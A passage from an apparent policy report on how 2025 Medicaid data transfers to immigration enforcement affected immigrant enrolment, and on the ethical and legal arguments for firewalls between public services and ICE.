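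Watson's result also helps account for a sharp drop in Medicaid use by immigrants and their children after Congress passed a welfare reform in August 1996. The reform made very few immigrants already in the country ineligible, as LSE Blogs' *Aggressive immigration enforcement discourages non-citizen parents from enrolling their citizen children* (2014) explains. Researchers had blamed the hostile climate around the law, but Watson attributes most of the drop to a surge in immigration enforcement at about the same time. Separating the two causes took nearly two decades, which is a reason for caution about studies of 2025, when several frightening policies also arrived together.

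Enrolment in public programmes can rise when the threat of deportation falls. *Parents' legal status and children's health insurance* (Tran, 2026) examines Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, which shields some people who came to the US as children from deportation. Tran compared parents on either side of a cut-off in the eligibility rules, who should otherwise be much alike. Among mothers who probably lacked legal status, eligibility raised the Medicaid enrolment of their US-born children by five percentage points. Tran found no similar evidence for fathers.

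Applicants to that programme must give the immigration authorities their address and fingerprints. This made mothers who applied easier to find, yet eligible mothers were more likely to insure their children. This suggests that people care more about what they expect the government to do with their information than about how much it knows.

### Enrolment since the 2025 data transfers

The Medicaid transfers to DHS began in June 2025, the same month that ICE arrests in California surged. Arrests averaged more than 3,200 a month from June to December, over three times the rate earlier that year (Ong, Luebeck and colleagues, 2026, *Medi-Cal Enrollment Declines Amid Heightened Immigration Enforcement in California*). This timing makes it very difficult to tell whether people left Medicaid because they feared data sharing or arrest.

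Ong and colleagues studied adult enrolment in Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, between July and December 2025. It fell by 4.8% in a group made up mainly of immigrants without legal status, whom the state had chosen to insure, and by 2.3% among all other adults.

| Part of the fall in the mainly undocumented group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Would have happened if the group had followed other enrollees | 33,400 | 48% |
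| Possible direct result of ICE arrests | 13,700 | 20% |
| Unexplained, and possibly a chilling effect | 22,900 | 33% |

The figure for arrests is probably too high, because not everyone ICE arrested had been enrolled. The chilling effect could therefore be larger than the figure in the last row. It could also be smaller, because that figure includes the effects of any other causes the researchers couldn't measure. Ong and colleagues say they have not shown cause and effect.

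Enrolment in the two groups was already moving in opposite directions in the first half of 2025, growing by 1.9% in the mainly undocumented group and shrinking by 1.3% in the other. If these trends would otherwise have continued, the comparison understates the effect. But California had opened the programme to all low-income adults only in 2024, so the first group's growth may have been about to slow anyway. In May 2025 the governor also proposed freezing enrolment for undocumented adults from 2026, which may have put some people off enrolling.

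Among people aged 26 to 49 in the mainly undocumented group, enrolment fell by 5.5% for Latinos and 6.0% for others. If people had left mainly because of the raids, enrolment should have fallen more among Latinos, who were more exposed to them. The similar falls are slight evidence that fear of street arrests was not the whole explanation. They fit better with something that affected everyone in the programme, such as the data transfers or the governor's plans.

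Later figures are harder to interpret. Public Health Watch (2026) counted more than 86,000 immigrants without legal status who left Medi-Cal or failed to get into it in January and February 2026. Their exit rate was six times that of other enrollees. California was cutting the programme by then, so the count includes both people who stayed away out of fear and people the state no longer accepted.

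Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *2m children in U.S. dropped Medicaid, CHIP since January 2025* (2026) cites a Georgetown University tracker showing 2 million fewer children enrolled in the two main public health insurance programmes than in January 2025. The total doesn't separate children of immigrants from other children, so it can't show whether fear contributed to the decline.

Apart from ICE obtaining their address, some parents may also fear that a child's Medicaid coverage will hurt their own applications for permanent residence. DHS has proposed changing the "public charge" rule, under which officials can refuse permanent residence to someone they expect to depend on public support. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Fact Checking Homeland Security Claims About Immigrants and Medicaid Coverage* (2026) discusses a projection that up to 1.8 million citizen children could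 lose coverage because of the proposal. A promise to keep a child's records secret might not reassure a parent who withdraws the child for this reason.

WBHM's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* reports that a December 2025 court ruling limited what Medicaid could share with ICE in the 22 states that had sued, but not in the other 28. Researchers could run a better test by comparing how immigrant families' enrolment changed in the two groups of states. They would have to allow for differences in arrests and in the states' own insurance rules. The test also depends on families knowing which group their state was in, and health officials broke the limits anyway. Families' fear may not closely match the legal limits. WBHM describes a mother who worries every day although everyone in her family has legal status.

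Evidence on clinic visits is mostly impressionistic. Between March and August 2025, Physicians for Human Rights and a partner organisation surveyed 691 health workers who treat immigrants, and 84% reported a significant or moderate fall in visits since January. The survey has no comparison with clinics that mainly treat native-born patients. It also began before the June transfers, so some of the reported fall must have had other causes.

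Visits fell during President Trump's first term too, when ICE had a policy of not using Medicaid information to find people. Seitz and Martin, in *As Trump’s raids ramp up, a Texas region’s residents stay inside*, cite a 2023 study of Boston, Minneapolis and Little Rock that found routine check-ups fell by 5% among children of immigrant mothers after the 2016 election.

None of these studies measures whether immigrants stopped filing tax returns after the IRS sent ICE their addresses. Alsan and Yang cite earlier work by Cascio and Lewis, who found that an amnesty for immigrants without legal status led more of them to file. Besides reducing fear, though, an amnesty can make people eligible for tax credits, which gives them another reason to file.

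### What immigrants tell pollsters

The largest recent survey on these fears is by KFF (2025), a health research organisation, and *The New York Times*. They questioned 1,805 immigrants between late August and October 2025, online, by phone and by post. They classed anyone who reported having no US citizenship, green card or valid visa as "likely undocumented".

| Answer | All immigrants | Likely undocumented |
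|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about health providers sharing patients' information with ICE or CBP | 51% | 78% |
| Avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care in the past year, so as not to draw attention to someone's immigration status | 12% | 46% |
| Stopped using such help since January 2025 for the same reason | 11% | 42% |
| They or a relative avoided medical care since January 2025 because of immigration concerns | 14% | 48% |
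| Number of respondents | 1,805 | 151 |
| Margin of error | ±3 points | ±10 points |

In 2023, 8% of immigrants and 27% of the likely undocumented had said they avoided applying for help. The increases since then are probably real, but the likely undocumented group had only 151 people, so the size of its increase is uncertain. Immigrants with legal status were also worried. Among naturalised citizens, 29% said immigration-related worries had harmed their health since January, as did 47% of immigrants with a green card or visa and 77% of the likely undocumented.

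The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. About 5% of immigrants said they had skipped or postponed their own care in the past year because of concerns about immigration status, compared with 14% in the table, where the question also covered relatives. Among people who had skipped care, 63% cited cost or lack of insurance and 19% cited immigration concerns. For children's care, parents cited immigration fears (14%) about as often as cost or lack of insurance (12%).

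The survey is less informative about schools. Twelve percent of immigrant parents said worries about immigration had changed a child's school performance or attendance, but the question combined the two, so some parents may have meant worse marks rather than missed days.

These answers are hard to compare with those of native-born people. KFF (2026) asked 1,343 American adults a similar question in February and March, and 59% said they were concerned about health providers sharing patients' immigration status with ICE or CBP. Taken literally, these results mean the general public was more worried than immigrants had been a few months earlier.

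But 86% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans were concerned, so many people were evidently giving a political opinion. A native-born Democrat who disapproves of the policy and a mother who is afraid to take her sick son to hospital can both say they are "very concerned". The sample also covers all adults, including immigrants, so it doesn't isolate the native-born. Questions about what people have avoided would allow a better comparison, but KFF asked only immigrants those questions.

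Even among immigrants, concern about data doesn't always mean personal fear. In a companion report from the same survey, KFF found that about four in ten worried that they or a relative could be detained or deported. A larger share, 51%, were concerned about health providers sharing information, so some of them must have been thinking of other people.

Fear may have grown since the survey. The press had already reported on the Medicaid transfers when it took place, but the government published its formal notice only in November 2025, according to KFF's *CMS Plans to Share Data with ICE Could Exacerbate Immigrant Families’ Fears*. The agreement behind the transfers became public in January 2026, as KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* notes.

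People believed that public services inform on immigrants long before these transfers. Alsan and Yang cite a 2017 survey of Los Angeles County in which 37% of residents worried that they, a friend or a relative might be deported. Of these, 80% (about 30% of all residents, including the native-born) thought that enrolling in a government health, education or housing programme would increase the risk.

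### Stated fear and recorded behaviour

In the KFF survey, 42% of likely undocumented immigrants said they had stopped using some form of public help since January 2025. In California's health insurance records, enrolment in a mainly undocumented group rose slightly in the first half of that year and fell by less than 5% in the second. Both figures could be accurate, because the survey covered the whole country and several kinds of help, while the records cover one state's health insurance and reflect people joining as well as leaving. Still, the gap is so wide that using the survey figure to measure how many people left Medicaid would be unwise.

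Enrolment records have the opposite weakness. They probably understate how much care people are giving up, because a woman who keeps her insurance card but no longer dares to see a doctor still counts as enrolled. Surveys can pick up some of this avoidance.

Surveys also have trouble getting answers from the people who are most afraid. Alsan and Yang cite Census Bureau research in which people listed as noncitizens in government files were less likely to answer a question about citizenship. A frightened person may hang up on a pollster for the same reason she avoids a clinic. But a survey can also bring fear to mind. Pedraza and Osorio found that Latino respondents said they were less willing to use public services after the interviewer raised the subject of immigration.

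Natural experiments such as Alsan and Yang's deserve the most weight in estimating how many people change their behaviour, because they compare what people did with a plausible estimate of what they would have done otherwise. But their results come out slowly. The data for Secure Communities end in 2016, and families may react differently to a government that openly shares health records.

### Consent, confusion and self-protection

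Interviews can explain a fear, though they can't show how common it is. For *Understanding experiences with compulsory immigration surveillance in the U.S* (2025), Owens, Eiger and colleagues interviewed nine advocates about life under SmartLINK, the check-in app for people awaiting immigration hearings. The advocates, four lawyers and five community organisers, had together supported thousands of immigrants. The researchers decided against interviewing the app's users because ICE had reportedly targeted immigrants who criticised it.

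The advocates doubted that users had meaningfully consented. Some said that staff threatened to put ankle monitors on people who complained or to return them to detention. One described officials keeping people's passports, sometimes in exchange for removing a monitor and sometimes while leaving it on.

All nine asked how the app tracks location. ICE says it can't continuously track a user's own phone, but one advocate kept hearing from people whose case officers had phoned to ask why they were in a particular place. These accounts don't prove that the app was tracking them, but the official explanations don't settle the question either. Owens and colleagues note that DHS's privacy assessment, ICE's website and the user agreement differ on when the app collects location. Better instructions for users wouldn't resolve that contradiction.

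Other misunderstandings could have serious consequences. One advocate said that people who checked in faithfully thought they had done everything required, but the app did not notify them of their court hearings.

Some users stayed away from their families to protect them. Advocates described people who avoided gatherings so they would not lead ICE to their friends. They also described a client who lost a place to live because undocumented housemates feared that officers would visit. The housemates had some reason to worry, since in 2019 ICE raided seven food plants in Mississippi and arrested 680 people, after choosing the sites partly from the locations of ankle monitors.

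The advocates were not neutral, since all of them said in some form that the app shouldn't exist when asked for advice to its developers. People for whom the app works well also have less reason to seek an advocate's help. The study is good evidence of the kinds of harm that can occur, but not of how many users suffer them.

For *Security at the Border?*, Dutta and Jensen (2026) spent three months at a London charity in 2024, interviewing three refugees, two asylum seekers, one migrant awaiting a visa decision and six staff members. Most of the people they met knew little or nothing about why officials had collected particular details or what would happen to that information. A caseworker said many asylum seekers didn't feel able to refuse a fingerprint scan because they feared refusing would damage their claim.

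Not everyone minded the checks. A refugee from Bangladesh said they knew little about personal data and were happy to be able to live and work in Britain. One caseworker, a former refugee, supported the checks because they had helped catch smugglers and people involved in war crimes. Another had lived in Britain for 30 years and become a citizen, but still felt like an outsider during border screening.

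Some participants signed the study's consent forms with initials or altered names, which the researchers saw as self-protection. The charity's staff chose which clients to introduce to the researchers, sat in on the interviews and translated where necessary. Clients who depended on the staff for help may have been reluctant to criticise the charity or say anything that could affect a pending case.

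In 2017, Guberek and colleagues interviewed undocumented immigrants in the United States who, according to Owens and colleagues, believed that ICE was constantly monitoring what they did online. Dutta and Jensen review other studies in which undocumented migrants used false names online and switched between means of communication, and asylum seekers sometimes avoided mobile phones. In Greece, some migrants altered their fingerprints so that the authorities couldn't use them to decide which country should handle their asylum claims.

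Native-born people also hide information from public services. *Minoritised Ethnic People's Security and Privacy Concerns and Responses* (2025) reports interviews with people from ethnic minorities, a group that includes many people born in Britain, about British health, social housing and energy services. Some interviewees feared repercussions if they disclosed personal details. Some gave only a broad ethnic category to protect their privacy, which also makes unequal treatment harder to detect.

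## Ethical arguments for and against treating immigrants' data differently

Monitoring that frightens people away from clinics does harm, but it may still be justified. Whether a government may monitor immigrants more closely than native-born people depends on what it may do to control its borders and what it owes to the people inside them. Philosophers have argued for decades about whom a state may keep out. They have written much less about how it may enforce that decision, and less still about data, so some of the arguments below extend a view about borders beyond what its author argued. Most of the arguments concern noncitizens, because naturalized immigrants have the same right to stay as anyone born in the country.

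### Control of the border

The political theorist David Miller defends states' right to turn most immigrants away. In *Border Regimes and Human Rights* (2012), he argues that there is no human right to cross borders freely, because human rights protect only what people need for a minimally decent life. A Canadian who wants to move to Norway can work, marry and worship in Canada, so Norway doesn't violate her human rights by refusing her. Refugees are different because a state that sends them back exposes them to persecution.

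Miller's paper doesn't discuss data. An argument for collecting more of it from noncitizens needs two further premises, the second and third below.

1. A state may decide which noncitizens enter and how long they stay, provided it protects refugees.
2. It can't carry out these decisions without knowing who has arrived and who has left.
3. Citizens may come and go as they like, so it doesn't need this information about them.
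4. Therefore it may collect information from noncitizens that it doesn't collect from citizens.

The Center for Immigration Studies (2025), an American group that favours stricter enforcement, argues in a comment supporting the border photograph rule that photographs would help to identify overstayers, impostors and trafficked children, as DHS also argues. It adds that officials often can't confirm that someone has left by land across the southern border until that person tries to come back. It considers a photograph a mild imposition because travellers have already had one taken for their passports. It also argues that an agency that ignored Congress's repeated demands for an entry and exit system would in effect be rewriting the law.

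The point about overstayers is the most useful of these because it explains why the rule treats noncitizens differently. The group praises "uniform biometric standards" for all travellers, although the rule lets citizens decline. It also overstates accuracy, saying that modern software makes very few errors across demographic groups, but the 2019 NIST study it cites found large differences in false positives between those groups. These differences matter less at a gate than in a search of a huge database.

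Even if a state may control its border, it may not use every means of doing so. In *Enforcement Matters* (2015), the philosopher José Jorge Mendoza imagines a government that can enforce its immigration policy only by holding every traveller for 96 hours and searching their body cavities. This would be wrong even though it treats citizens and foreigners alike. Mendoza concludes that a state without acceptable means of enforcing its policy has to change the policy, and should admit more of the people already drawn by jobs and relatives. A defender of border checks can accept this limit and reply that photographing travellers falls well within it. That seems right, but it doesn't show that other ways of finding overstayers are acceptable.

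The third premise also means that this argument can't justify the American practice of keeping naturalized citizens' old visa photographs where immigration officers can search them. Once Emre becomes a citizen, the state no longer needs to know whether he has left. Officials may want to keep some of his file in case he obtained his citizenship by fraud, but that is a different purpose and probably requires a much smaller file.

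### Agreeing to the conditions

Emre chose to apply for a visa, knew what information he had to provide and could have stayed at home. If a state may attach fair conditions to a benefit that people are free to refuse, he has little reason to complain about the ones he accepted.

Asylum seekers have much less choice, but Miller's argument about them doesn't depend on what they chose. He argues that a woman who says she will face torture at home is claiming protection that a state owes only to people in that position, so she must accept a reasonable procedure for checking her claim. The state can treat her as having agreed to a fair and accurate procedure, whether or not she did. Miller calls this "normative consent", a term he borrows from the philosopher David Estlund. He uses the idea to explain when a state may detain asylum seekers, which he thinks it should do only as a last resort. The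 idea fits interviews and fingerprinting better, because they are much milder than detention.

The legal scholar Christopher Muhawe thinks this kind of consent is worth little. In *The (In)visible Immigrant's Privacy*, a 2025 article about refugees and asylum seekers in the United States, he describes "data surrender", in which people give up information because they need safety, food and medical care and are in no position to bargain. Someone who refuses to be fingerprinted may lose her case. The forms may be in a language she can't read, and she may have to pay for her own interpreter. To work while she waits, she has to apply for a permit and hand over more information. Until January 2025, most asylum seekers at the Mexican border also had to book their appointments through a phone app that collected their photographs and locations.

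Pressure alone doesn't make consent worthless. A patient who will die without an operation can validly agree to one, and the surgeon didn't cause the illness. But she has agreed only to that operation, so the hospital can't also take her kidney for someone else. An asylum seeker's consent likewise covers only what officials need to decide her claim. Consent also doesn't cover terms that change afterwards. People who joined Medicaid while ICE had a policy of not using Medicaid information to find them did not agree to its later use for that purpose.

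Muhawe accepts that officials need some personal information to identify people, prevent fraud and protect the public. He objects to "extraneous" information, which he says includes religion, sexual orientation, pregnancy, tattoos and social media accounts. This list is too broad, since an asylum seeker who says his government persecutes gay people can hardly expect officials to disregard whether he is gay. Muhawe's objection is stronger when the details have no bearing on the asylum claim.

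Muhawe is also concerned with what happens after people give up their data. Companies combine locations, searches and social media contacts into a profile of a person, which others can use to refuse that person a job or a loan. People who know that officials are watching may also hide beliefs or parts of their past to seem acceptable, which Muhawe calls "personality curation". He calls the later use of people's information against them "weaponization". For example, an asylum seeker might name a cousin in Houston to support her account, and officers might look for her at the cousin's house if her claim fails. Muhawe proposes letting refugees and asylum seekers have their data deleted when they become citizens.

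### Catching up with newcomers, and sparing everyone else

Joan's government has known about her since she was born, and it has her school, tax and passport records. When Emre arrived, it had only documents from another government, which it might not have been able to check. On this view, taking his fingerprints merely brings what it knows about him closer to what it knows about her.

This is a fair argument for asking newcomers more questions, but it weakens with time. After three years the government has Emre's face, fingerprints, employer, address and travel dates, and probably knows more about him than about Joan. A defender can reply that new evidence may emerge about his past, or that his fingerprints may match those of someone who applied earlier under another name. These are reasons to keep a record of who he is, but not to go on collecting information about his daily life.

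Another argument for treating immigrants' data differently is that it spares citizens pointless checks. A citizen can't overstay a visa, so searching for overstayers among citizens will find nobody. If 90 out of 100 passengers are citizens, checking only the other ten spares 90 people and misses no overstayers. This works at passport control because passengers have already shown which passport they hold. In the street, an officer first has to find out who is a citizen, which is itself a check. Officers who don't want to stop everyone will rely on cues such as appearance, language or neighbourhood, and will still stop citizens who share those cues with immigrants.

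### Citizens who share immigrants' origins

Mendoza (2014), in *Discrimination and the Presumptive Rights of Immigrants*, starts his main argument from a principle that most defenders of border control accept, that a state must treat its own citizens as equals. The philosopher Michael Blake had used this principle to argue against selecting immigrants by race, because a state that does so tells citizens of the excluded race that they are inferior. Mendoza extends the principle from admission to enforcement. If officers mostly question people who look Mexican, citizens who look Mexican will bear burdens that other citizens don't.

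Mendoza proposes that enforcement should burden all citizens equally, as when an airport scans everyone's bags. Equal treatment isn't enough, because a government could comply by demanding papers from everyone on the street. He adds that everyone must be protected from excessive enforcement, including by a presumption that they are in the country lawfully. Since citizens and immigrants live together, officials can't reserve these protections for citizens. He concludes that the state must justify its enforcement, and that immigrants don't have to justify their presence first.

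His main example is Latinos in the United States. Roughly 80% of immigrants without legal status were of Latin American descent when he wrote, although most Latinos were in the country lawfully. He cites a 2007 survey in which just over half of Hispanic adults worried that they, a relative or a close friend could be deported.

Data systems can create the same inequality without an officer seeing anyone's face. A search of Mexican visa photographs is more likely to return a false match for a native-born Texan of Mexican descent than for one of Polish descent. The Dutch student-grant rules gave higher risk scores to students with non-European backgrounds, including native-born citizens. Family ties can have a similar effect. A November 2025 proposal, on which the American privacy group EPIC (2026) commented, would let the immigration service require biometrics from anyone, of any age, who files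 an application or is associated with one. A native-born woman who sponsored her immigrant husband's application could have to give fingerprints, while her sister who married a citizen would not have to.

Enforcement of any kind may be impossible to spread equally. Speed cameras mostly catch people who live near main roads, and few would say this makes them second-class citizens. Mendoza can answer that, besides being inconvenient, repeated checks mark some citizens as people who don't really belong. This answer is persuasive when citizens are checked because of their ancestry, but less so when they are checked because they sponsored a spouse, since officials then have a specific application to examine.

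Mendoza also claims that nobody can consistently both oppose discrimination and believe that states have a presumptive right to control immigration. That doesn't follow if some forms of enforcement meet his standards, and a photograph at passport control seems to come close. Defenders of that right could therefore accept his standards but reject his conclusion. They would still have to apply the standards to each new system and check which citizens suffer most from its mistakes.

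### Privacy without a passport or a vote

Mendoza's argument for protecting immigrants starts with citizens. A more direct argument is that privacy protects interests that don't depend on citizenship. It lets people see a doctor without their employer finding out, confide in friends and hide from a violent former husband. If these interests are the reason to protect Joan's privacy, they are also a reason to protect Emre's. Muhawe therefore calls privacy a human right. Some immigrants need more privacy than most citizens, because the government they escaped may still be looking for them.

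Miller's work suggests the objection that citizens have many rights that aren't human rights, such as the right to vote, and that being able to decline an airport photograph may be another. But he also holds that a state can't legitimately govern a territory unless it protects the basic rights of everyone there, including tourists and people who entered illegally. The dispute is then about which kinds of privacy are basic rights. Miller's test is whether people need a right to live a minimally decent life. The right to refuse an airport photograph probably fails that test, while being able to tell a doctor the truth without endangering oneself is much more likely to pass.

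Noncitizens also have fewer ways to get a bad system changed. If software wrongly stops thousands of citizens, they can vote against the government at the next election, whereas foreigners have to hope that others will object for them. A survey reported in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that voters will. The 1,550 respondents, all adults in Finland, were willing to accept false positive rates of 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel from software that screens passengers for possible terrorists and serious criminals.

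At the first of these rates, the software would flag 147 of every 1,000 innocent air passengers. Wernick and colleagues note that Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, but also question whether people properly consider harm to others. These respondents could at least imagine being flagged themselves, whereas voters might tolerate even more errors in a system that checked only foreigners.

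Children can't vote either, yet democracies protect them to some extent. Immigrants can sue, and many have relatives who vote. Miller adds that someone trying to enter a country has no human right to vote in it. All this is true, but Emre could correct the system in other ways, such as by seeing his file and appealing to an independent official. His lack of a vote is a reason to give him stronger rights of this kind than Joan has. American law does the opposite, because the Privacy Act protects Joan but not people on temporary visas.

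*Immigration Enforcement and Domination* is more pessimistic about such remedies. It argues that immigration bureaucracies can't avoid dominating migrants, because migrants are inherently vulnerable and enforcement extends across borders, and it concludes that borders should be much more open. A reader who finds that conclusion too drastic can still accept the argument about domination, at least for people whom officials can remove before a court hears their complaint.

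### Carens's firewall

Joseph Carens, a political philosopher known for defending open borders, has also argued for separating public services from immigration enforcement. In a 2008 article he assumed for the sake of argument that states may exclude and deport irregular migrants, meaning people who live in a country without permission. His case can be set out like this:

1. A state must secure certain basic rights for everyone on its territory, including police protection, emergency medical care and schooling for children.
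2. People don't really have a right if using it exposes them to deportation.
3. If police, hospitals and schools report irregular migrants, using these services exposes them to deportation.
4. Therefore the state must stop these services from passing information to immigration enforcement.

Carens calls this separation a firewall. He wrote that "it makes no moral sense to provide people with purely formal legal rights" if they can't exercise them. He doesn't claim that a hospital visit gives a patient permission to stay, and officers could still deport her if they found her some other way. According to Crooked Timber's *The Ethics of Immigration symposium* (2014), he argued in a later book that irregular migrants who have lived in a country for many years are also owed legal status, but the argument for a firewall doesn't depend on that.

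Domestic abuse is perhaps the clearest example. A woman without legal status has the same right as anyone else to call the police about a violent partner. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) describes a British campaign against data sharing between the police, victim support services and immigration officials. The campaigners say this sharing stops migrant women from reporting abuse. If a woman's partner knows that calling the police could get her deported, the sharing gives him another way to control her.

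Miller replies that Carens exaggerates. He says the woman can call the police, though at some risk, and if she doesn't, she is trading one right for the advantages of staying in the country. Miller developed this reply in a 2016 book. *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration* (Mendoza 2020) summarises it as a distinction between denying people their rights and deterring them from using those rights. A fugitive who hides in a cramped room without food is hungry because he doesn't want to go to prison, and nobody would say the state is denying him food. Miller adds that if a criminal approaches the police about something else and they discover his crime, they may act on what they learn.

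Miller concedes, however, that some people may be psychologically unable to use a service because they have a strong but mistaken fear that the state will send them back to danger. He accepts that if there are many such people, the case for a firewall is correspondingly strong. The studies of avoidance are another problem for his argument, because some of the people who went without food stamps or Medicaid were citizens. The fugitive example may fit a father, but it doesn't fit his six-year-old son who misses a doctor's appointment, because the son is a citizen and isn't hiding from anyone.

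Mendoza also objects that the police example treats law enforcement as one body, when liberal states deliberately divide it. The FBI can't take over an ordinary assault case from the local police, even if that would be useful, because such limits help prevent a police state. If local police also enforce immigration law, they can use it as a pretext for stops and searches that they couldn't otherwise justify.

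Another worry is that a state with a firewall would be working against itself. Boswell argues in *The Elusive Rights of an Invisible Population* (2008), a reply to Carens, that guaranteeing people's rights while reserving the power to deny them residence creates serious problems of coherence and feasibility. Miller is also unsure whether a modern state could manage this. But states often keep information from their own agencies for good reasons. American tax law, for example, protects the returns of people who have no right to work, because the government wants them to pay tax. The next section examines whether firewalls work in practice.

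The argument covers only services that people need to exercise basic rights, a limit its supporters sometimes overlook. Hospital care clearly qualifies, a fishing licence doesn't, and a driving licence could be argued either way.

### Information and its setting

Contextual integrity offers a way to judge such cases without first deciding which rights are basic. Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, developed the theory, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people gave it. Those norms cover whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. A patient expects her doctor to send a blood sample to a laboratory and perhaps a bill to an insurer, but she doesn't expect any of them to send her address to a deportation officer. Doing so would violate her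 privacy even though her neighbours already know where she lives.

The norms of a setting should also serve its purpose. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) explains that in health care they support a healthy population by balancing the aims of patients, doctors and insurers. The theory therefore doesn't require a patient's agreement to every transfer. For the same reason, collecting data properly is not enough. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which applies the theory to AI systems that remember their users, argues that an assessment of privacy harm must also consider whether anyone later transfers the information to another setting or draws inferences from it there.

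Contextual integrity conflicts with laws that protect only sensitive kinds of data. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) rejects as exaggerated the belief that AI can infer everything from everything, which would make it pointless to protect one category of data more than another. But the paper agrees that the category alone isn't enough and that a law must also consider who receives the data and why. In the Medicaid litigation, for example, Judge Chhabria's December 2025 ruling kept medical information from ICE but allowed the agency to have the addresses of people in the country unlawfully. That is a sensible compromise under a rule based on sensitivity, but under contextual integrity it protects the wrong data, because ICE mainly wanted the addresses.

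Critics complain that the theory favours whatever people are used to. According to *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016), it starts with a preference for established norms but allows new ones that serve the setting's purposes better. A government therefore can't make a transfer appropriate just by adding a warning to the Medicaid form. It would have to explain how the transfer helps health care, which is easy for an eligibility check and very hard for a search for people to deport.

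Contextual integrity is less helpful when two settings have conflicting purposes. Many American states require hospitals to report gunshot wounds to the police, and few people would find this scandalous, although it does nothing for the patient's treatment. An outside purpose is sometimes important enough to override a clinic's norms. Under the theory, such a transfer of data needs a special justification, but people can still disagree about whether deporting someone who has overstayed a visa is important enough to justify it.

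### A photograph, a hospital record and a fraud score

The case for treating noncitizens differently is strong at passport control. The officer has to know who is entering, travellers expect to prove their identity, and everyone has already shown which passport they hold. Carens's firewall doesn't apply, because a border officer isn't providing medical care or protection from crime. Contextual integrity also gives no reason to object to photographing travellers there. It does give a reason to object if police later search the photograph in an unrelated investigation, even though taking it was fair.

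The argument for border checks establishes only that a state may collect what it needs to decide who enters and to confirm who has left. It doesn't establish that immigration officers may use every record the state holds to find people, even when a record, such as a hospital patient's address, would help ICE enforce immigration law. A defender of that use would also have to show that officers can't find these people in less harmful ways and that the benefit of finding them outweighs the treatment that frightened patients will miss, and explain why citizen children should bear part of the harm. Making the records more accurate wouldn't help, because a perfectly accurate list of patients' addresses would, if anything, frighten people more.

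A proposal far narrower than a search of 79 million enrollees would be much easier to defend. For example, the law could let a judge order a hospital to reveal the address of a named man with a deportation order and a conviction for a violent crime. Most patients would have little to fear from that, and Miller's comparison with the police would fit it quite well.

The argument from border control is weakest for a benefit-fraud score. A claimant who is a citizen or has permission to live in the country is no longer asking to enter, and fraud, like the crimes in *Huber*, is not a matter of nationality. Immigrant and native-born claimants accept on the same terms that officials may check their forms, which is a reason to check everyone by the same standard. Contextual integrity is of little use to critics here, because an agency that uses benefit records to check benefits is keeping them in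 their original setting. Mendoza's objection is stronger. In the Swedish and Dutch audits, the extra checks fell on a category that included native-born children of immigrants, who had never asked any state for permission to enter.

A defender of the score would first need random checks showing that the groups make mistakes at different rates. The score would also have to find mistakes that a less unequal method would miss, and innocent people would need a quick way to clear themselves without losing rent money in the meantime. Even then, some people would think it wrong to investigate a careful claimant because others with similar backgrounds make more mistakes. The score is probably easiest to defend for a benefit that people lose when they move abroad, as with the Danish model that uses foreign ties. Those ties are somewhat relevant to the rule the agency is enforcing, but so is a native-born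 pensioner's house in Spain, and a fair model would have to count that as well.

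## Legal barriers to data sharing, and how well they have held

Several American states have written something like Carens's firewall into law, and a European human rights body has recommended one since 2016. The details vary widely, and they determine whether an immigration officer can get Emre's address from his doctor, the local police or the office that issued his driving licence.

### What a firewall forbids

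Under a complete firewall, public services don't ask about immigration status unless they need it for their own work, and they don't pass personal details to immigration officers except in a few listed circumstances. People can also go to court over a breach.

ECRI's *General Policy Recommendation No. 16* (2016) asks governments to free schools, hospitals, housing bodies and welfare offices from any duty to report people they suspect of being in the country unlawfully, and to ban these services from sharing data on them. ECRI is the anti-racism commission of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The recommendation says officials should need an authorisation before seeking protected personal data, based on national security or on reasonable suspicion that a named person is involved in crime. ICE's search of Medicaid enrollees would plainly fail that test.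 The recommendation is not binding, and it does not ask governments to change deportation law.

The California Legislature's *California Values Act* (2017) is binding but covers much less.

| | European recommendation | California Values Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who should comply | Public and private bodies in education, health, housing, welfare, employment and justice | Law enforcement agencies |
| Questions about status | Schools and clinics should not require immigration papers that people can't obtain | Police may not question or investigate people for immigration enforcement |
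| Data to withhold | Any personal data of people suspected of unlawful presence | Home and work addresses, other personal information and, usually, release dates from jail |
| Exceptions | Exceptional circumstances set out in law, with judicial review and a right of appeal | Public information; release dates of people with certain convictions |

California is extending this approach beyond the police. A 2025 law gives other state and local agencies until 1 January 2027 to adopt the model policies in the California Attorney General's *Promoting Safe and Secure Government Access for All* (2026), or their equivalent. Under these policies, front-desk staff must pass every request from immigration officers to a lawyer or a trained colleague, and must not confirm that a person is in the building unless the law requires it.

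Under federal law, states and cities cannot forbid their staff to tell immigration authorities about a person's citizenship or immigration status. Courts have read this law narrowly, and in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld California's limits on sharing other information. California can therefore forbid a police clerk to give ICE an immigrant's address, but it may not be able to stop the clerk from saying that the person's visa has expired. The address is usually more useful to ICE, since the federal government issued the visa and knows when it ran out. Some lower courts have found the federal law unconstitutional, but no appeals court has ruled on that question.

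California's constitution also gives everyone an enforceable right to privacy against both government and private bodies, but people have to know about a data transfer before they can sue over it.

Driving licence records need separate rules because police forces look them up through shared networks. Since 2020, agencies on California's network may use only criminal history from it for immigration enforcement, according to the statute on FindLaw. The statute makes an exception for immigration status. Nineteen states issue licences to residents regardless of immigration status, according to *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026). In those states, a licence file may contain the current address of someone who appears in few other official records.

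### The Illinois audit

A number-plate camera photographs every passing car. Software reads the plate and stores it with the time and place, so police can later search for a plate and see where the car has been.

In 2023 Illinois banned operators of these cameras from sharing the data to enforce immigration or abortion laws, according to Capitol News Illinois. In June 2025 Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias ordered an audit. His office said police in Texas had illegally used Illinois data to look for a woman in an abortion-related matter.

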